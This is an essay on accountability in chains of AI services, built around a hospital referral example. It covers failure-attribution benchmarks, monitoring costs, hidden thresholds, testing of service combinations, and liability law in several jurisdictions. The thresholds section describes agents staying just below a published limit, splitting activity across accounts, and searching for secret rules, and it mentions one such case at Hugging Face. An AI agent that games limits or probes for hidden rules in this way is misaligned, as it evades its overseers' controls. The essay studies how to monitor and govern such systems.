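The 80.3% figure probably overstates how well these methods work on real failures. It comes from the Who&When Pro benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) reports that researchers created each of the benchmark's 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run, so the cause of each is known. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in the benchmark that can reveal the answer.

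Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a related weakness in their own tests with customer-service agents. A rule that always blamed the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on some sets of failures. Most of these agents had given up, and the labels placed the failure at that point by convention. The researchers replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 contained a step that had made success impossible. Several published methods do beat such rules on Who&When, so some of the measured skill is real.

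### Failures with more than one cause

Which service is at fault can also depend on the definition used. Suppose the hospital adds a service to check translations, and the checker passes the letter with the missing "not". The translator is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because its mistake came first, but the checker is at fault under Chen and colleagues' definition, because the letter was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents an expert-labelled benchmark that allows for several defensible answers.

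Replaying the work avoids some of these disputes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that runs a step again many times, because a language model may respond differently each time, and measures how often the outcome changes. The hospital could restore the missing date and see how often the patient then gets an urgent appointment. It could also keep the list undated and ask the scoring firm to change how its model treats undated symptoms. If both changes work, either firm could have prevented the delay, which the hospital would not learn from a method that names only one firm. But every firm would have to keep its old versions and let the hospital run them.

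All these experiments start with a run already known to have failed, as *CatchBench* (2026) points out, but the hospital first has to find the failed letters.

### What monitoring costs

In their July 2026 article on monitoring, Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. Storing and processing every model call, tool call and exchange between agents would be impractical, and the data would be split among several companies that don't share it. They recommend recording less about low-risk work, such as summarising meetings, and more about decisions such as loans. They also point to computer networks, where operators may log one data packet in every thousand.

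When several firms handle the same case, separate random sampling rarely leaves a complete record of it. If the hospital's four firms each independently keep a random tenth of their records, the chance that all four keep their records of any given letter is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If they all keep records of letters whose reference number ends in 7, they store the same amount but have a complete record of one letter in ten. Even then, nine out of ten complaints would concern a letter with no record.

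Checking activity live takes extra computing. Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for violations of the company's policies, at first added 23% to the cost of running the model. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the company reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the light check flagged. This works only if the light check flags the output that needs closer review. It would not flag a symptom list for lacking a date, for example, if it examined only the list and the list otherwise appeared normal.

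People then have to read the alerts. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares a model's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. When they allowed it to flag 10% of good runs, 25% of its alerts were real failures if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% were if 1% failed. These figures imply that it catches about 63% of failures. On 10,000 letters, of which 100 went wrong, the hospital would get

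- 63 correct alerts,
- 990 false alarms, and
- 37 failures with no alert.

At five minutes per alert, staff would spend about 88 hours finding the 63. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first. A language model asked to judge the runs did worse in their main test, calling 99% of them failures. The hospital might not be able to use the better detector, because the detector needs access to the inside of the model, which even the firms that run the services may not have. Staff who review many false alarms may also start to miss real ones. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres, who do similar work, experience burnout.

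Joining logs reduces the privacy of the people in the records. A joined log of the referral would put a patient's name, symptoms and appointment in one place, although the hospital had deliberately kept these details from most of the firms. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail each party sees and how many records it can open. A regulator might see only totals, a researcher might see records without names, and an investigator might see one named patient's record after showing good reason. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments and AI companies could use logs for surveillance. The logs would reveal more about a person as agents handled more of that person's affairs.

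### Public and hidden thresholds

Suppose a platform pauses any agent that sends more than 1,000 messages a minute. Agents that know the limit can send 990. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this on the basis of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it, but they report no measurements of agents doing it. An owner could also stay under the limit by dividing the activity among several accounts. Financial regulators have a partial answer to that problem. Chan and colleagues describe how the CFTC collects the identities of traders above a certain size so that it can add up their accounts at different brokers.

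Tomašev and colleagues propose secret, changing triggers, which they compare to a financial audit in which the company doesn't know exactly what the auditors will examine. An agent that can't see the limit has to stay well away from it or risk being paused. Secrecy also makes it harder for agents to adjust one measured quantity while the underlying risk keeps growing.

But outsiders couldn't check whether the operator applied a secret threshold equally to everyone, including its own competitors, or how many false alarms it caused. A paused firm would have little basis for an appeal. Secrecy can also give agents a reason to search for the rules, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

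A platform could avoid some of these problems by publishing a range and keeping the exact number secret. It might choose a new threshold each day, at random, between 500 and 1,000 messages a minute. Firms would know that anything up to 500 was safe. For an agent sending *x* messages a minute within the range,

chance of a pause = (*x* − 500) / 500

An agent that sends 900 messages in a minute has an 80% chance of exceeding that day's threshold, so agents can no longer stay just below a known number. The platform could publish each day's threshold afterwards so that outsiders could check how it had treated different firms. Agents could still send 499 messages every minute, so the lowest possible threshold has to be one the platform can tolerate all agents approaching at once.

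### Choosing which combinations to test

Monitoring finds problems after services have started working together. Testing could find some of them earlier, but 30 services can form more than a billion combinations. A hospital that always uses the same chain of services needs to test only that chain, while a marketplace that lets customers choose their own services has to decide which combinations to test.

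Software testers often handle this with pairwise testing, which covers every pair of options in as few runs as possible. Suppose a marketplace offers three products for each of the four steps in the referral. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible chains, but nine are enough to try every pair of products together:

| Chain | Translation | Extraction | Scoring | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
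| 2 | A | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | C | C | C |
| 4 | B | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | B | C | A |
| 6 | B | C | A | B |
| 7 | C | A | C | B |
| 8 | C | B | A | C |
| 9 | C | C | B | A |

One of these chains would combine the extraction product that omits dates with the scoring product that needs them, whichever two products those are. To detect the fault, the testers would still have to include a letter with a recent date and compare the final appointment with what a doctor would choose. The nine chains cover only a third of the possible combinations of three products, so they could easily miss a fault that occurs only when three particular products are used together.

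Testers can also choose combinations at random. If 300 randomly chosen combinations all pass, testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all combinations would fail the same test. This holds however many combinations there are, so the method is attractive for large markets. But 1% of a billion combinations is ten million, and someone looking for a harmful combination will not choose at random.

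For severe harms, it makes more sense to start from the forbidden result and work backwards. If *d* is dangerous, testers can list the services that produce *d*, then the services that supply their inputs, and test these groups first. This requires some idea of what each service can do, and testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Tomašev and colleagues propose adding automated attackers that search for failures in whole groups of agents, and continuing these tests after the market opens. Drexler expected developers to learn from experience which arrangements produce surprises and avoid them. This would work better if firms told each other about their failures.

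Each update makes some earlier test results out of date. If one of 30 services changes, testers have to retest 29 of the 435 pairs, along with any larger groups that include it. They can do this only if the firm announces the change.

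## Assigning responsibility when a chain of services causes harm

When a chain of AI services harms somebody, each firm in it can usually blame another. EU rules that take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to win compensation for harm caused by software. But the injured person must still show that a product was defective, and a chain can cause harm even when all its products work as their makers intended.

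### Many hands and one letter

Suppose the Portuguese letter describes *aperto*, a tightness in the chest, and the translation service writes "discomfort". Many readers would accept that translation. But tightness is a more typical sign of heart trouble, so the scoring service rates the case one level less urgent than it would have for "tightness". The booking service books an appointment for six weeks later, and the patient has a heart attack in the fourth week.

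In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the "problem of many hands". He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each person by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the two simplest answers, blaming the most senior official and blaming the organisation as a whole.

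In the hospital case, almost no one is responsible under that test. The translation firm contributed to the delay but did not know that one word would change a score. The manager who bought the services knew that nobody would compare the letters with the scores, but had no part in translating this letter.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She listed three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and firms own software while disclaiming liability for it. Her examples include the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for defective consumer software, under which the producer pays for the harm even if nobody can prove carelessness.

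### What the patient has to prove

Suppose the hospital is in Ireland. The patient could sue it for negligence under Irish law by showing that it took less care than it should have. The patient could also claim against the software's makers under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), without proving carelessness. The directive covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet.

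Under the Directive, the patient must prove an injury, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Every firm in the chain would have a reply:

| Possible defendant | The patient's argument | The likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Translation firm | "Discomfort" lost a warning sign | The translation was reasonable |
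| Extraction firm | The symptom list didn't flag a vague term | The list matched the English letter |
| Scoring firm | One change of wording should not move a score so far | The score was right for the list |
| Booking firm | Six weeks was too long | The slot matched the score |
| Hospital | No doctor checked the letter | The hospital relied on products sold for this purpose |

Causation is also difficult to establish. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the word "tightness" would have led to an earlier appointment, and a 60% chance that an earlier appointment would have prevented the heart attack. Each link is more likely than not, but the chance that both hold is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. If a court asks whether the translation probably caused the heart attack, the patient could lose because 48% is below 50%. Each uncertain link added to the chain lowers the probability further.

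The Directive partly eases the patient's burden of proof. Once the patient makes the claim plausible, a court can order a firm to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the patient must first show that the defect or link is likely. The firm can then try to rebut the presumption.

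Under these rules, the patient could obtain whatever logs the firms kept, which may be more useful than the presumptions. A court would probably need an expert to interpret the logs, because automated methods often identify the wrong step as the cause.

The patient also needs to know which law applies. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, regardless of when the injury occurs. A patient injured in 2027 by a translation service that went on sale in 2025 might have to use the 1985 directive, which doesn't say whether software is a product. A substantial update could count as a new product, so the firm's update history might determine which law applies.

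### Harm without a defective part

When several firms are liable for the same damage, the Directive makes them jointly liable, so the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. That firm can then seek contributions from the others. But this applies only to firms that are themselves liable. In the case of the missing date, the extraction and scoring services both met their specifications, so each firm could argue that it was not liable.

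Courts must consider how a product will foreseeably interact with other products used with it. If symptom lists often lack dates, a scoring service that treats undated pain as long-standing may be defective even though it follows its specification.

The other answer is that the hospital made its own product by connecting the four services. Under the Directive, a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. If the whole chain counts as a product, it could be defective even when each part is sound. Component makers have a defence if the fault lies in the design of the product that contains their component, which would leave the hospital to pay. Courts have not yet decided whether separate services connected by one customer form a single product.

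### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties that firms must meet before anyone is hurt, but it gives the patient no right to compensation. Its heaviest duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the firm that develops it and sells it under its own name. These duties include managing risks, keeping logs and making human oversight possible. The scoring service could count as high-risk, either as a tool for emergency triage or as a medical device that needs outside certification. The translation and booking services probably would not.

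The hospital can become a provider without developing anything. Under the Act's rule on value chains, which the European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces, a customer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A hospital that told a general chatbot to rate the urgency of emergency patients could therefore take on all of a provider's duties.

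The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement would apply to a company whose language model runs inside the scoring service. It might not apply to the translation firm, which supplies the hospital and has no dealings with the scoring firm. The rule therefore suits parts inside one product better than separate services in a chain.

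The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the routes by which a system becomes high-risk. A component must now be intended by its provider to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance don't qualify. A translation service sold for convenience could therefore fall outside the definition even though a patient's safety depends on its wording.

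The amendment also postpones the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. According to the Omnibus, the delay is needed because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared on 24 July 2026 and is in force.

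The delay also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The patient can't use a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties to trigger this presumption until almost a year after the Directive takes effect, or almost 20 months for AI in products. Existing rules on medical devices may fill part of the gap.

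### California's limit on blaming the AI

California has taken a narrower approach. Under its law AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. This removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers, blaming the computer.

AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation. The patient must still prove negligence or another ground for liability, and the defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame one another. AB 316 is therefore most useful when one firm's agent acts unexpectedly, as in the PocketOS case, and much less useful to a patient who faces four firms and a hospital.

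A firm's share of the blame also matters more in California than under the EU Directive. Suppose a patient wins $200,000 for lost earnings and $300,000 for pain in a negligence case, and the jury puts 10% of the fault on the translation firm. Under Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, the firm could have to pay all $200,000 for lost earnings but only $30,000 for pain. If the other defendants are bankrupt, the patient cannot collect the remaining $270,000.

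### Guidance from Singapore and Australia

Singapore relies on guidance instead of new liability rules. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (22 January 2026), presents IMDA's framework as a living document, and IMDA published a revised version in May. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

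IMDA first considers the organisation that deploys an agent, then the rest of the value chain, which includes model developers, platform providers, tool providers and the firms that build the finished system. It advises deployers to check their contracts for gaps in security, performance and data protection. If a supplier won't log its tool calls or explain how it handles data, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. The hospital could follow this advice by refusing to send letters to any firm that won't name its subcontractors.

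The framework also suggests ways to check whether human approval is working. Reviewers who almost never reject an action, or who decide very quickly, may be approving actions without checking them. If a nurse accepts every urgency score within two seconds, the hospital has someone to blame, but the nurse's approval does little to protect patients.

In August 2026 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study it had commissioned from the Gradient Institute. The study sorts deployments into three tiers: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an agreed set of rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no common authority. It makes no policy recommendations, but for each risk it identifies who is in a position to act.

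An organisation can easily misjudge its tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers changes if one of them starts using an agent. The hospital might believe its contracts cover the whole chain even though the extraction firm's agent is buying help from an unknown third party.

In one example, a company allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong, and in practice the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could have avoided this by checking again before it committed, or the marketplace could have allowed a cooling-off period.

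For disputes like this, Reid and colleagues suggest that each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions. Signing stops a firm from later denying that it vouched for a record, though it doesn't prove the record is true. They also think the shared agreement can allocate liability in advance. The hospital's four contracts could do this, but the patient is not a party to any of them, and under the EU Directive firms can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

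### Rules for models and rules for combinations

Some of the best-known AI laws apply only above a threshold for a single model's training compute (the number of basic calculations used to train it) or a single developer's revenue.

| Law | Who it covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | More than 10²⁶ operations |
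| California's SB 53, stricter duties | Large developers of frontier models | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million |

These laws can fail to cover a powerful combination of small services. Thirty models trained with 10²⁴ operations each would use 3 × 10²⁵ in total, three times the EU threshold, but none would reach it alone. A thousand firms with revenue of $1 million each would earn $1 billion together, but none would count as large in California. Training compute is also the same whether one copy of a model is running or 1,200, the number of agents that shared a message board at OpenAI.

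Adding up the compute of connected services would not solve this. The hospital's chain might exceed a compute threshold because it includes a large translation model, even though it can only book appointments. A group of small models with the right tools could be more dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The services in a chain can also change from one task to the next, so a regulator would need to decide which ones to count and when.

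Defenders of the current thresholds can reply that most services run on a few large models, whose developers these laws already cover. If almost all popular agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini, a regulator can influence thousands of services by supervising three companies. Those companies can test their models for dangerous abilities and cut off customers who misuse them. Supervising them is much easier than inspecting every small firm that adds a prompt and a few tools to a model.

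The reply is convincing for dangers that come from a model's own abilities, but weaker for those that come from the connections between services. The hospital services could each run on a thoroughly tested model and still lose the date, and two shops' pricing programs could keep prices high without doing anything that a safety test would flag. The reply also weakens if firms move their work to small specialised models.

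The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use it, but this still regulates at the level of the model. Firms that adapt a model rarely take on its developer's duties, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally apply those duties only when the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The Act's high-risk rules avoid the problem because they apply according to what a system is for, not how much computing went into it. A chain that decides who gets urgent care could fall under them even if every part is small. This works when somebody has declared a purpose for the whole chain, but nobody does that for services that find each other in open exchange. Regulators could keep the computing thresholds for models and add duties for anyone who connects services for a sensitive use.

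### Reporting incidents along a chain

Under the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident involving its high-risk system within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Because the provider's reporting duty concerns high-risk systems, the postponement probably delays it too. Organisations that use such a system must tell its provider about serious incidents. Medical devices mostly follow their own reporting rules.

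Hospital staff would tell the scoring firm about the heart attack. Neither the hospital nor that firm would have an obvious reason to tell the translation firm, which could go on writing "discomfort" in letters to other hospitals. A better rule for chains would be to send the notice, with the letter's reference number, to every firm that handled the case.

SB 53 would not help here because it does not cover a late appointment. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control that injures someone. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

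Public incident databases miss most of the subtle failures that firms discover internally, and Reid and colleagues think these should be collected too. For shared environments, they suggest an agreement that requires participants to report incidents to one another, since a fault that spreads through many firms may cause visible harm in only one.

Firms will be reluctant to do this if a patient's lawyers can use the reports in court. US aviation has reduced a similar problem by having NASA, instead of the aviation regulator, collect confidential safety reports. A scheme for AI services could also have a body other than the regulator collect reports, as long as patients could still obtain the original logs.

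### Liability for the operator or for every firm

Lawmakers could make whoever operates the orchestrator liable for everything the chain does. The patient could then sue one defendant without having to find the faulty step. The operator chose the services and can test them together, so it may be better placed than anyone else to prevent harm. It could recover some of the damages from its suppliers through its contracts.

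However, holding the operator liable gives firms a reason to avoid being the operator. They could let services find one another without an orchestrator, or put the orchestrator in a separate company with few assets. A law could also hold liable whoever profits from the arrangement, but courts would then have to trace payments as well as messages between the services.

Joint liability protects the patient better when one of the firms goes bankrupt. Suppose the damage is €300,000, and a court finds the translation firm 60% responsible and the scoring firm 40%. If the translation firm is bankrupt and each firm owes only its own share, the patient gets €120,000. With joint liability, the patient gets the full €300,000 from the scoring firm.

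The scoring firm then pays €180,000 more than its share because of a company it did not choose and may never have heard of. Small suppliers might leave the market or refuse medical work, which would increase dependence on a few large firms. The EU Directive lets small software suppliers agree with the maker of the final product that the maker won't seek repayment from them, but the patient can still sue the suppliers directly.

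### Treating a collective like a firm

If a company's product injures somebody, the law already makes the company pay, and the victim doesn't have to identify the employee who made the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI agents could form "group agents" much as people form corporations, and that such a group could have something like beliefs and aims that differ from its members'. Lawmakers could require a stable collective of services to register, hold its own assets and name a person to represent it in court.

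This would help when no single part is defective, because the collective would answer for the result. But it could also protect the people behind the collective. Company law usually limits what owners can lose, so a collective with €10,000 would pay only a small part of a €300,000 claim unless the law required more capital or insurance.

It may also be unclear who belongs to the collective and who owns it. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. As with deposits, a penalty would change behaviour only if it reached the people who build or run the agents.

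### Compulsory insurance

Drivers in most countries must have insurance so that the people they injure get paid. A similar rule for AI services would help injured patients get paid even if the firm responsible is bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to demand logs, joint testing and limits on access, and could charge less for a chain that had them. Product Law Perspective already advises firms to check that their policies cover the wider liability under the EU Directive.

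Insurers depend on their customers not all making claims at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. The expected total is €10 million a year, or €10,000 per hospital. If the claims are independent, there will rarely be more than 20 in a year, so an insurer with €20 million available can nearly always pay.

Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals use the same scoring model, and the 1% is the chance that a faulty update harms a patient at every one of them. The average cost is still €10,000 per hospital, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and €1 billion in a bad one. It would have to hold far more money, exclude shared failures from its policies or rely on the government to cover extreme losses. Holding more money would raise prices, and excluding shared failures would leave patients unprotected when the most people were hurt.

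Insurers also lack the data to estimate that 1%, because failure reports leave out runs that caused no harm and firms keep changing their models. A compulsory scheme would generate better data over time, but early premiums would be partly guesswork.

### Licensed private auditors

Regulators often lack the staff and technical knowledge to inspect AI systems. In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI firms would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which one.

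Private auditors could be especially useful for chains. The hospital's four firms may not want to show one another their logs, but a licensed auditor could read all of them in confidence and find the missing date. The auditor could also test new versions of the services together before the hospital used them.

The weakness is that firms would choose and pay their own auditors. A strict auditor could lose customers to a lenient one, and TRUSTe's certificates for websites show that a paid seal can mean little. The government could withdraw a lenient auditor's licence, but it would first have to notice the problem, which requires some of the expertise it was relying on auditors to provide.

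Changing how auditors are hired and paid can make audits more reliable. In a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by repeat measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors the plants hired themselves, and the plants then polluted less. But there is not yet a standard instrument for measuring how safely four services work together, as there is for measuring smoke from a chimney.
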